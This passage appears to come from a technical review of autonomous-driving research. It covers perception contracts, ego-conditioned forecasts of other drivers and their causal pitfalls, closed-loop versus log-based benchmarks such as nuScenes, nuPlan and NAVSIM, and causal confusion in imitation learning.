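provided that $S\Phi$ is below 1 and the vehicle stays within the distance over which $S$ was measured. (The theorem as printed omits the $S$ in front of $d_0$, though the steps of its proof lead to it.)

In the lane example, the training data cover offsets up to 0.2 metres with no error, so $R_0 = 0$. At 0.8 metres, which is 0.6 from the data, the error is 0.5, so $S = 5/6$. For any $k$ up to 1, a steady perception error moves the car by at most the same amount, so $\Phi = 1$. The distance from the data is then at most $6d_0$. With perfect perception the new controller would settle at 0.5 metres, so $d_0$ is 0.3 and the bound is 1.8 metres, far beyond the measured range of 0.6. To stay within that range, $d_0$ must be at most 0.1, so the car must settle at 0.3 metres or less, which again requires $k$ to be at least one third.

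This guarantee covers the worst case, which a sampled percentage does not. However, the proof applies to vehicles with linear equations of motion, and estimating $S$ requires a dense grid of samples around every training example. With ten values per dimension, each grid has a thousand samples for a lane-keeping car with three dimensions and a trillion for the drone with twelve.

### From the estimate back to the truth

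A perception contract gives the permitted outputs for a known true state. On the road, the car has the output but not the true state. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, train a network to act as an *inverse perception contract*, which takes an estimate and returns a region that should contain the true value. The training penalises regions that miss the true value and regions that are too large, since a region that covers everything would always contain the true value.

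A real quadcopter used the inverse contract to land on a pad, where it had to switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres wide. Most of the perception error came from combining camera and position data recorded at slightly different moments. The contract's region for the quadcopter's position missed the true position in less than 0.2% of test cases. The quadcopter landed safely with the contract, and a version without it failed.

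Inverse contracts of this kind are more exposed to closed-loop shift than ordinary ones, because the likely position behind a given estimate depends on how often the vehicle visits each position, while the image from a given position does not. The faulty lane module outputs 0.3 metres for every offset from 0.3 upwards. In a log with no offset above 0.3, the true offset is exactly 0.3 whenever the module outputs 0.3, so an inverse contract learned from the log would return a tiny region around that value. Under the new controller, the true offset could be 0.7. An inverse calculated from an ordinary contract for the whole lane would avoid this error, because it includes every position that could produce the estimate, however rare.

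### Correcting perception on the road

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* adds a rule for using the inverse while driving. A network maps each perception output to a set of possible true states. The software picks the riskiest of those states within the invariant set and gives the controller the reading that perfect perception would have produced there. If a detector places the car in front at 30 metres and the possible distances run from 22 to 35 metres, the controller acts as if the distance were 22 metres.

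The paper proves that this keeps the vehicle in the invariant set under two conditions. The set of possible states must always contain the true state, and any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The second condition is natural for following distance, because braking hard enough for a 22-metre gap is also enough for a 30-metre gap. It is harder to meet for steering, because cars at the left and right edges of a lane are equally far from the centre but need opposite corrections. If the possible states include both edges, acting on the "riskier" one may steer the car out of its lane.

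*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* reports tests of 54 scenarios in CARLA, which combine three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 were safe with true positions, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with learned perception. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and these drives took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. In the remaining 12, the true state was sometimes outside the predicted set, so the proof's first condition failed. On separate test data, the predicted set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

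The paper's results also differ sharply between controllers, which it does not discuss. All three used the same speed control and differed in how they steered:

| Steering method | Unsafe before correction | Safe after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit (aims at a point ahead) | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley (uses heading and distance from the path) | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic steering | 15 | 15 |

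The perception networks, roads and weather were the same in each row. The correction was trained on three hours of driving under one safe controller. Pure pursuit may have taken the car to positions that were rare in that data, so the predicted sets were wrong more often. Or it may tolerate errors less well. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring how often the predicted sets contain the truth under each controller, rather than the single figure of 91.2%.

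## Predicting other drivers when the planner's own move affects them

Other drivers react to the car, so a planner choosing between several moves needs forecasts of how they would respond to each one, including moves that nobody made in the recordings. A contract for lane keeping only has to bound errors in perceiving lane markings, because the car's actions don't move them.

A car on a slip road has to merge into a gap on a motorway while a van approaches the gap from behind. The van's driver can ease off, which leaves room for the car, or hold speed, which closes the gap. Suppose a log contains 1,000 such merges that all look the same at the start. In the first second, 400 of the van drivers ease off unprompted. The car drivers watch the van during that second and then decide whether to pull in. If they pull in ahead of a van that has held its speed, half of the van drivers brake late and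 make room.

| Van in the first second | Merges | Recorded driver pulls in | Van makes room in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eases off | 400 | 360 | 400 |
| Holds speed | 600 | 60 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 420 | 430 |

### Forecast first, plan second

In the simplest arrangement, prediction forecasts the van's path $s$ from the observed scene $x$, and planning then chooses the plan $a$ with the lowest expected cost $c$:

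$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s \mid x)}\big[c(a, s)\big].$$

The forecast $p(s \mid x)$ is the same for every plan. In the log, the van makes room in 43% of merges. If the planner requires a 90% chance that the van will make room before it pulls in, it will wait for this van and then the next, until the car has stopped at the end of the slip road.

The forecast matches the log exactly, but the log includes 540 vans that held their speed and had no reason to brake, because the recorded driver stayed on the slip road. If half of them would have braked for a car that pulled in, as half did in the 60 recorded cases where the driver pulled in, then 700 of the 1,000 vans would make room if the car pulled in every time. The forecast therefore underestimates how often pulling in would work.

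Researchers met the same difficulty with robots in crowds. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, describes the "freezing robot problem": once a scene is complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, had argued that the problem has little to do with the forecasts for individual people or the uncertainty in them. The merge example fits this argument, since no improvement to the 43% forecast would get the car onto the motorway. Trautman and Krause proposed forecasting the robot and the people together, assuming that people make room for the robot as they do for each other.

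### Forecasts that take the ego plan as input

*Ego-conditioned prediction* forecasts the other road users given a candidate plan for the ego vehicle. The planner replaces $p(s \mid x)$ with $p(s \mid x, a)$, so each plan gets its own forecast:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s \mid x, a)}\big[c(a, s)\big].$$

Rhinehart, McAllister and colleagues (2019), in *PRECOG*, built a network that moves all vehicles forward together, one step at a time. The position of vehicle $i$ at step $t$ is

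$$S_t^{i} = \mu^{i}(S_{1:t-1}, \phi) + \sigma^{i}(S_{1:t-1}, \phi)\, Z_t^{i},$$

where $\phi$ holds past positions and the laser scan of the scene, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are outputs of the network, and $Z_t^i$ is random noise that stands for the driver's unknown decision. To ask what happens if the ego vehicle heads for a certain goal, the software chooses the ego vehicle's $Z$ values to suit that goal and leaves the others random. In one of their examples, a stopped car is likely to move off if the ego vehicle makes space and to stay put otherwise. Rhinehart and colleagues report that forecasts for all the vehicles became more accurate when the network received the ego vehicle's goal. They did not carry out the plans on a vehicle.

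Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues at Waymo (2021) tested the idea on far more data. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, they trained a network on 19 million recorded scenes, equivalent to 18 years of continuous driving. For each scene, they picked one vehicle at random and gave the network that vehicle's true future path as an extra input. They left this path out of 5% of training examples so the same network could also forecast without it.

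With the extra input, the average distance between forecast and actual positions, weighted by the probabilities of the network's six most likely paths, fell 10%, from 3.49 to 3.14. The error of the most accurate of the six paths fell only 3%, which suggests that the extra input mostly helped the network choose between paths it had already proposed, such as easing off and holding speed. On Argoverse, a public set of recorded drives, the error of the most accurate of six paths fell about 1%, from 0.749 to 0.741.

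Tolstaya and colleagues also used the network to score how strongly two vehicles interact. The score is the mutual information between their future paths, which is the average KL divergence between the forecast for B with and without A's path:

$$I(S^A, S^B) = \mathbb{E}_{s^A}\Big[ D_{KL}\big(p(S^B \mid s^A)\,\|\,p(S^B)\big)\Big].$$

This score worked better than distance for choosing up to four vehicles to consider when forecasting the automated vehicle's own path. But mutual information is symmetric, so the score for the car's effect on the van equals the score for the van's effect on the car, and a planner can't use it to determine which driver is responding to which. Tolstaya and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. When two cars slow down side by side because a traffic light changes, the network can't distinguish this from one car slowing because of the other.

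### Going ahead as evidence and as a decision

In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) argue that this limit makes ego-conditioned forecasts dangerous for planning. In a recording, a car pulling in ahead of the van is evidence that the van was already slowing down, because otherwise the car's driver would probably have waited. A planner's decision to pull in is not evidence that the van is slowing down.

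In the log, the recorded drivers pulled in 420 times, and the van made room in 390 of those cases. The ego-conditioned forecast therefore gives a 93% chance that the van makes room if the planner pulls in, which meets the planner's 90% requirement. If the planner then pulls in at all 1,000 merges, the 400 vans that ease off make room, and so do half of the other 600, so 70% of the vans make room. The other 300 do not, compared with about 70 implied by the forecast.

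The notation $do(a)$ marks an action that someone imposes, regardless of what led to it in the data. Let $h_t$ be the van's state and $r_t$ the car's. If each responds to the other one step later, the two forecasts for a planned path $r_{1:T}$ are

$$p(h_{1:T} \mid r_{1:T}) \;\propto\; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(h_{t+1} \mid h_t, r_t)\; p(r_{t+1} \mid h_t, r_t),$$

$$p(h_{1:T} \mid do(r_{1:T})) \;=\; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(h_{t+1} \mid h_t, r_t).$$

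The extra factor in the first line is the recorded driver's policy, which gives more weight to van behaviour that would have persuaded that driver to pull in. In the merge, the 40% of vans that ease off get a weight of 0.9 and the 60% that hold speed get 0.1, so the share that eases off becomes $0.36/0.42 = 86\%$. In the first forecast, most vans therefore make room a second before the car moves. The second forecast leaves the share at 40% and gives $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 70\%$.

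An open-loop test cannot reveal the error, because in the log the 93% forecast comes true 93% of the time. The input is the scene plus the car's whole future path, and the correct forecast for that input changes when the planner replaces the recorded driver, so the failure is not simply covariate shift. The van's step-by-step response stays the same, so a forecast built from those steps can stay accurate when the planner changes.

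Tang and colleagues demonstrated the overconfidence in a simulation of two cars approaching a crossing point. Both started 15 metres away, the human's car at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5. The robot planned to accelerate hard to 10 metres per second. In the conditional forecast, the human always gave way and the cars never collided. When the robot carried out the plan, the human sometimes did not give way, or began braking much later than forecast. The slower car would normally accelerate like that only after the other had begun to yield, so the acceleration made yielding seem certain in the conditional forecast.

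### Closing the leak from the future

The fix is to build the network so that each part of the forecast depends only on earlier parts of the ego plan. PRECOG's step equation already has this form. Tang and colleagues checked another published network, Trajectron++, on the nuScenes recordings. They split the ego vehicle's next six seconds into three segments and measured how much each improved the forecast for the first two seconds, using Shapley values, which average the effect of adding one input over all combinations of the others. The second and third segments come after the motion being forecast, so they should contribute nothing, but they accounted for about 40% of the total contribution.

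The cause was one connection that fed a summary of the whole ego path into the network before it forecast the first step. Removing it brought the contribution of the later segments to practically zero. It also changed the scores, for which lower is better:

| Score on recorded drives | No ego path | Whole ego path | Step by step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance error, best of six | 1.73 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
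| Final distance error, best of six | 4.02 | 3.76 | 3.72 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 1.86 | 1.61 | 1.77 |

The corrected network kept the gain in distance but lost about two-thirds of the gain in likelihood. A benchmark based on likelihood would rank the leaking network higher, so Tang and colleagues propose first excluding any network whose later segments contribute more than a small amount. Waymo's network also received the whole path at an early stage, and some of its 10% gain may have come from the same kind of leak.

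Even a predictor that uses no information from the future can be wrong if it doesn't receive something that influenced the recorded drivers. In the merge, the corrected forecast is right because those drivers decided by watching the van's motion, which the predictor also receives. Suppose instead that the recorded drivers pulled in ahead of those 60 vans because the van's driver had flashed the headlights, and that only 20% of the other 540 vans would brake for a car. The true share of vans that make room is then $(400 + 30 + 108)/1{,}000$, or 54%, but a predictor that doesn't receive the headlight signal still gives 70%. The changing traffic light causes the same error if it is missing from the predictor's input.

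Removing the leak can also remove a real influence. *Prediction by Anticipation* (Banijamali, Rohani and colleagues, 2021) treats drivers as moving partly in response to what they expect others to do. A van driver who sees a car's indicator may slow down before the car changes lanes. If the predictor receives positions but no indicators, it can infer the signal only from the later lane change, which the corrected network cannot use. Adding the indicator to the car's state at each step would let the network learn the response without looking ahead.

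In either case, the prediction the planner needs depends on rare data. Only 60 of the 1,000 recorded drivers pulled in ahead of a van that had held its speed, and the estimate that half of such vans brake comes entirely from those 60. Tang and colleagues recommend a separate check that warns the planner when a candidate plan is unlike those in the recordings. DAgger's remedy, which is to have an expert label what the car should have done from a new position, doesn't extend to the van because the expert cannot know what the van's driver would have done there.

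A planner can avoid much of the need to predict how other drivers will react by watching them for a second before it commits. In the invented log, pulling in only ahead of vans that have slowed is always safe, but the planner misses the gap 60% of the time. Such a planner needs forecasts that update quickly more than a perfect forecast for a fixed plan.

### Eight predictors on the log and in traffic

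Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, compared forecast accuracy with driving quality in SUMMIT, a simulator of dense traffic in which other road users react. They used eight predictors, ranging from a rule that every vehicle keeps its current velocity to large neural networks. The learned ones were trained on scenes from the same simulator, so a difference between training and test roads could not explain the results. With each predictor, a planner controlled the car's speed in 50 scenarios, each about 50 metres long. The driving score averaged safety, speed and smoothness.

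They measured forecast error twice, once on a fixed log and once while the planner was using the predictor. The first error is static and the second dynamic. A useful error measure should fall as driving improves, so the ideal correlation between the two is −1. Their figures imply these correlations:

| Planner | Static error and driving score | Dynamic error and driving score |
|---|---|---|
| RVO (reacts to the next moment) | 0.00 | −0.77 |
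| DESPOT (searches over uncertain futures) | +0.65 | −0.51 |

With DESPOT, the car tended to drive better when it used predictors that were less accurate on the log. Tran and colleagues attribute 77.0% of the mismatch between log accuracy and driving performance for RVO, and 70.3% for DESPOT, to the "dynamics gap", meaning that each predictor changes how the car drives and so how others behave. The dynamic error also includes errors in scenes that were not in the log, so these figures do not isolate the other drivers' reactions.

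The percentages also overlap, so they cannot be read as shares of a whole. For RVO, scoring the best of several forecasts instead of a single one improved the correlation with the static error by 0.70, almost as much as the 0.77 gained by measuring error in the loop. Together, these gains exceed the total mismatch of 1.00. With only eight predictors, a correlation as strong as 0.51 in either direction would arise by chance about one time in five. The evidence against the static error is stronger than the evidence that the dynamic error is a sufficient replacement.

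The time a predictor takes also matters. Tran and colleagues ran DESPOT in real time and then slowed the simulated world so that the planner had 30 times as long:

| Predictor | Time per forecast | Driving score in real time | Driving score with 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.779 |
| LSTM (a small recurrent network) | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.766 |
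| HiVT (a larger network that uses the map) | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbours in the training data | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.692 |

In real time, the crudest rule, which assumes constant velocity, produced the best driving. In the merge, a forecast that the van will keep its speed is wrong whenever the van slows down, but a planner that gets a new forecast almost immediately can correct the mistake while the gap is still open. The comparison favours fast predictors, because DESPOT makes many forecasts in each search and the simulator supplied the true positions of other road users. Even with 30 times as much time, the larger network did not outperform the constant-velocity rule.

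### Training on the predictor's own rollouts

By 2026, researchers were training predictors on the states that their own forecasts lead to. Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, apply this to a network that forecasts the ego vehicle's own path. The vehicle then follows the path, which makes the network a policy as well as a predictor. From a recorded starting point, training proceeds in four steps:

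1. The network outputs several six-second paths, and the software selects the one closest to the recording.
2. The simulated car follows the start of that path.
3. The network forecasts again from wherever the car has got to.
4. Training compares every forecast with what remains of the recorded path, so the network learns to steer back to it.

The recording replaces DAgger's human expert. On nuScenes, when the car followed one forecast for all six seconds, it collided in about 3% of cases with or without this training. When the network made a new forecast every half second, the version trained only on recordings collided in 3.95% of cases and the version trained this way in 3.08%, a reduction of 22%. The reduction was 35% on DeepScenario, a set of busy junctions filmed by drones, and 17% on Argoverse 2. On nuScenes, both versions still collided more often with a new forecast every half second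 than with one every two seconds.

Yadav and colleagues also found it better not to let an error in a later forecast adjust the earlier forecast that led to it. When they allowed this, the network had its fewest collisions at the replanning interval used in training and did worse at others. They suspect that it learned to steer into positions that made the next forecast easy, instead of learning to recover. Krueger and colleagues had raised a similar concern about recommender systems.

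Yadav and Meisen (2026) warn in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* that a network trained among vehicles that replay a recording can learn to wait for a gap that the recording guarantees. So during training they had a second network drive some of the surrounding vehicles, each with a goal taken from its recorded future. Collisions fell by up to 27.0% on nuScenes and 79.5% on DeepScenario compared with training on recordings alone. But the surrounding vehicles replayed the recording during testing, as they did in Gao and colleagues' scenes, so these figures do not measure whether the car had learned to negotiate. When Yadav, Bohn and Meisen tried simulated neighbours of this kind, the neighbours mostly reproduced their recorded paths, and replay gave similar results with less computation.

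*Flow-ERD* (Hwang, Om and colleagues, 2026) points out that a traffic model that reacts has its own closed loop, and so its own compounding error. Several recent methods fine-tune the model on its own runs and pull those runs towards the recording. CAT-K, for example, takes the model's most likely next moves and picks the one that ends closest to the recorded position. RoaD generates many runs and trains on those that stay near the recording. Both reduce the accumulated error, but Hwang and colleagues warn that such methods may narrow the range of behaviour. If the van eased off in the recording, a fine-tuned van may ease off in nearly every run, and a planner that always pulls in will then look safe in the simulator.

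Flow-ERD adds a term that rewards variety to the fine-tuning objective, to preserve less common behaviour. Hwang and colleagues report that it achieved the highest realism score in the test round of Waymo's traffic-simulation challenge, and more variety than the other reproducible methods on the validation data. The realism score compares each scene with the one recorded future. If the recorded driver stayed on the slip road, the score cannot measure how often a van would have refused to make room had the driver tried to merge.

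## nuScenes and nuPlan: scores on logged data against driving

Researchers usually report a planner's quality as a score on a public benchmark, a fixed set of recorded scenes with a fixed scoring rule. Many of these rules measure how close the planned path comes to the one a human drove. Tran and colleagues found that a predictor's accuracy on logged data was a poor guide to driving performance, and the same problem affects planners.

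### Two ways to score a plan

In an open-loop test, the planner receives a recorded scene and outputs the car's positions $\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_T$ for the next few seconds. If the human's positions were $p_1, \dots, p_T$, the average displacement error is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|\hat p_t - p_t\| .$$

nuScenes, a set of about 1,000 recorded scenes mainly from Boston and Singapore, is the usual test set for this measure, over three seconds. A plan half a metre to the left of the human's path has an error of half a metre, whether that space is an empty lane or a kerb. A safe lane change that the human did not make counts as a large error. Many papers therefore add a collision rate, which is the share of plans that overlap a recorded road user.

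In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out the start of the plan, moves the car and asks for a new plan. The score then depends on collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort. nuPlan, built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, does this in runs of 15 seconds. Its other vehicles can behave in two ways. Replayed vehicles repeat their recorded motion whatever the car does. Reacting vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed $v$ and its distance $s$ to the vehicle ahead:

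$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left(1 - \Big(\frac{v}{v_0}\Big)^{\delta} - \Big(\frac{s^*}{s}\Big)^2\right).$$

Here $a$ is the largest acceleration, $v_0$ the target speed, $s^*$ the safe distance and $\delta$ a constant. In the earlier merge, a replayed van that held its speed would hit a car that pulled in ahead of it, while a reacting van would always brake. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) calls replayed traffic too aggressive and IDM traffic too passive. nuPlan also gives the planner a map and the true positions of everything around it, so its closed loop leaves out perception errors.

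### Forty-five steering networks

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well log error predicts driving. They trained 45 networks to steer from camera images in the CARLA simulator, with between 0.2 and 80 hours of training data, and saved each network at 11 points during training. Each saved version then attempted 25 routes in a town it had never seen, while a program controlled the speed. They discarded the half with the largest log errors and correlated the error of the rest with the share of routes completed:

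| Error measured on the log | Size of correlation with routes completed |
|---|---|
| Squared steering error, forward camera | 0.39 |
| The same, with disturbances added to the recorded driving | 0.54 |
| The same, on images from three cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute steering error, forward camera | 0.61 |
| Share of frames with the wrong choice of left, straight or right | 0.65 |

The side cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resemble what a car sees when it has turned away from the road. ALVINN and PilotNet used such views for training, and here they made the test more informative.

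Discarding the worst half of the networks tends to lower a correlation, because the remaining networks differ less. But a developer choosing between good networks faces the same narrow range. Codevilla and colleagues simulated that choice in 12 comparisons of two to four networks. The network with the lowest squared error drove best in 6 of them, and random picks would have been right in 4 or 5. Choosing by a measure that counts errors relative to the size of the correct steering angle would have been right in 10.

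Two networks had similar average errors on the log, but one completed most driving trials and the other crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A large error in a turn lasts only a few frames, so it hardly changes the average. Surprisingly, adding up errors over successive steps did not improve the correlation with driving performance, even though repeated errors to one side take a car off the road. This is possibly because the sum includes only errors at positions the human driver reached, and not how the network steers from other positions.

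These results come from one simulator and cover only steering. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still says it is unclear whether common offline tests reflect driving on the road.

### Higher on the log, lower on the road

nuPlan allowed the same comparison with real traffic data. Dauner and colleagues tested several planners on 1,118 scenarios, with all scores from 0 to 100:

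| Planner | Log accuracy | Driving, replayed traffic | Driving, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules, with a learned extension) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

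Across the first six planners, the correlation between log accuracy and driving performance in reactive traffic is −0.92. PDM-Open had the best log accuracy of any planner, although its only inputs were the car's own recent motion and the centre line of its route, with no information about other vehicles. In one scenario it followed the human's lane on the log but veered off the road in closed loop because it extrapolated its own small errors. IDM chose a different lane from the human in that scenario, which lowered its log accuracy, but it stayed on the road throughout.

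PDM-Closed makes 15 plans by combining five target speeds with three sideways positions. It simulates each plan for four seconds, assuming other road users keep their speed and direction, and carries out the highest-scoring plan. Its scoring rule closely resembles nuPlan's, so part of its lead comes from optimising what the benchmark measures. It cannot change lanes and needs a detailed map.

PDM-Hybrid shows that a planner's log score can have little to do with how well it drives. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, while the log score covers eight. Dauner and colleagues kept PDM-Closed's plan for those two seconds and used a learned network to adjust the rest towards what a human would do. This doubled the log score from 42 to 84 and left the driving unchanged. When the network adjusted the first two seconds as well, the log score rose to 87 and the driving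 score fell to 58. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. The challenge averaged the log score with the two driving scores, so the learned extension helped it win without improving its driving.

The human driver's recorded path scores 94 when the other vehicles replay their logged motion and 80 when they react according to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The tests are otherwise identical. The human chose that path in response to the real drivers, and IDM vehicles behave differently. A planner that copied the path perfectly would lose the same 14 points.

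### Planning without a camera

On nuScenes, researchers mostly compare *end-to-end networks*, driving models trained as one network from sensor data to planned motion. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a small network with no camera or laser input. Its 21 input numbers gave the car's motion over the previous frames, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network's average error was 0.29 metres, against 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD, two well-known camera-based networks. Zhai and colleagues call their own network an "impractical toy" that could not drive in the real world.

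The command also contained information from the future, because it was "left" or "right" whenever the human's path would move more than two metres to that side in the next three seconds. But even without the command, the error was only 0.35 metres.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, investigated why this works. *Ego status* is the car's own speed, acceleration and rate of turn. They removed the past positions from the small network's input, since a human driver had produced them, and tested the camera-based networks with and without ego status. They also counted how often a planned path crossed the kerb:

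| Planner | Average error | Collisions | Kerb crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego status and command only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD without ego status | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD with ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD without ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD with ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

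Without ego status, both camera networks had larger errors than a rule that never turns, partly because the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes. In the kerb column, though, the never-turning rule does far worse than every other method.

Li and colleagues then gave VAD blank images. It could no longer detect anything, but its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they left the images unchanged and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres, because VAD was mostly continuing the car's current motion.

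Optimising for displacement error can therefore make a planner worse. When Li and colleagues trained their planner to also recognise the road layout, kerb crossings fell from 4.26% to 2.60%, but the average error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres. The kerb measure is also flawed, because a planner that outputs a nearly stationary trajectory scores very well on it.

### Copying the last action

Continuing the current motion works on a log because the current motion is the human's. Suppose a network sets each steering angle by giving weight $w$ to the previous angle and $1-w$ to the correct angle it works out from the image, and then adds a small constant error $b$. While the human holds the wheel steady, the previous angle in the log is correct, so the network's error is just $b$. On the road, the previous angle is the network's own and includes its previous error $e_{t-1}$. If the correct angle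 stays the same, then

$$e_t = w\,e_{t-1} + b, \qquad\text{which settles at}\qquad \frac{b}{1-w}.$$

With $b = 0.1$ degrees and $w = 0.95$, the error is 0.1 degrees on the log and 2 degrees on the road. Training tends to increase $w$ because a human's steering barely changes between frames, so the previous angle often predicts the next one better than anything the network can extract from the image. Spencer and colleagues' car, which kept braking after one mistake, had the same fault.

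de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe the general problem, which researchers now call *causal confusion*: the learner mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause. In their example, a network's camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This is accurate on nearly every frame of the log, but on the road the light never comes on, because the network never starts to brake. Covering the dashboard would make the network drive better, although it would then have less information.

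They confirmed this in simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the input. In Pong, this reduced the error on held-out recordings but also lowered the score in play. They also cite driving experiments by Wang and colleagues in the game GTA V. A network that received the car's past positions had a lower error on recordings than one that did not, but it covered little more than half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions.

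The log doesn't show which inputs a network should ignore, because a network that relies on the dashboard light fits the log at least as well as one that responds to pedestrians. de Haan and colleagues therefore train one network to work with any of the $2^n$ subsets of its $n$ inputs by hiding a random selection in each training example. They then find a good subset by letting the network drive with different ones, or by asking an expert about the situations where the network's actions differ most between subsets. They report that the expert version needs far fewer labels than DAgger. Both versions assume that the inputs are already separate factors, such as "brake light" and "pedestrian", which image pixels are not.

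Causal confusion commonly produces a car that stops and does not restart. If a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light, a log with ten frames per second contains about 300 frames of a stationary car and only one in which it begins to move. The rule "if stopped, stay stopped" is wrong only on that one frame. The next frame of the log shows the car moving regardless of what the rule predicted, but a car that follows the rule on the road stays stopped.

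*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) named this the *inertia problem* and counted a case whenever a car stood still for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures grew with more training data because the extra hours mostly repeated the same situations. The best results usually came from 10 hours of data rather than the full 100.

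As a partial remedy, they also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, so that it would learn visual signs of when cars move. In an unfamiliar town with new weather, this raised the share of completed routes from 66% to 90% on empty roads, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. According to *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023), the movement of other vehicles can prompt a stalled car to set off again, which may be why the problem matters most on empty roads.

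Training in the loop addresses the cause more directly. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network by letting it drive in nuPlan's replayed traffic and rewarding it at every step for staying close to the human's position and speed. The target is still the human's path, as in the displacement error, but the network starts each step from wherever its own driving has taken it. The same network scored 54 in replayed traffic and 32 in reacting traffic when trained by plain behaviour cloning, and 90 and 87 when trained in the loop. This comparison overstates the benefit, because the best planners trained on logs use additional techniques and reach 90 and 83.

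Ego status, which includes the car's speed, helped the network that Canevaro and colleagues trained in the loop but made planners trained on logs drive worse. One of those planners, Diffusion Planner, lost nearly 10 points when it received more ego status. Speed is useful to a driver, and it becomes misleading only when the network learns from recordings of a human controlling the speed. On nuPlan, the rule-based PDM-Closed still has the higher score in reacting traffic, a 92 from 2023.

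### Four seconds of simulation

Closed-loop tests of camera-based planners need a new image for every position the car reaches, which is slow and often unrealistic. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a compromise that needs no new images. The planner receives one recorded scene and outputs a path for the next four seconds. A simulated controller drives the car along that path while all other road users repeat their recorded motion, and the planner gets no second look. Each scene then receives the score

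$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

NC is zero if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC is zero if the car leaves the road. EP measures progress, TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time gap to others, and C measures comfort. A plan can therefore differ from the human driver's and still get a full score.

NAVSIM also removes easy scenes. On the full set of recordings, a planner that simply keeps its speed and direction scores 79% and the human driver scores 91%. NAVSIM drops every scene in which that planner scores above 80% or the human scores below 80%. On the remaining scenes the planner scores 22% and the human 95%, so continuing the current motion is no longer enough to do well. The filter probably also helps with the inertia problem, because it removes most frames of waiting at a red light but can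 keep a frame in which the human pulls away. A planner that stands still in such a frame gets no points for progress, which limits its score to 7/12, or 58%.

The NAVSIM paper reports that, on 396 similarly filtered scenes, the NAVSIM score matched nuPlan's closed-loop score much better than nuPlan's distance-based log score did. Some of this agreement comes from the setup, because NAVSIM's score reimplements nuPlan's closed-loop score and the comparison mostly used replayed traffic on both sides. The planners also received true positions and a map, because nuPlan cannot render camera images. The match therefore doesn't establish that NAVSIM ranks camera-based planners correctly, which is its main use.

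The earlier car with the faulty lane detector would pass such a test. If each step lasts half a second, the car is only 46 centimetres from the centre of its lane after four seconds and leaves the lane after 8.5 seconds. More importantly, NAVSIM would give the detector a single image from the recorded driver's position, where the detector makes no mistakes.

Cao and colleagues extended the benchmark in 2025 with pseudo-simulation, which also scores planners on views near the logged path. This builds on the earlier finding that side cameras raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.77. It still leaves out errors that build up over a long drive and take the car beyond those views. The second version of NAVSIM also scores traffic-light compliance, driving direction and lane keeping, according to *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026).

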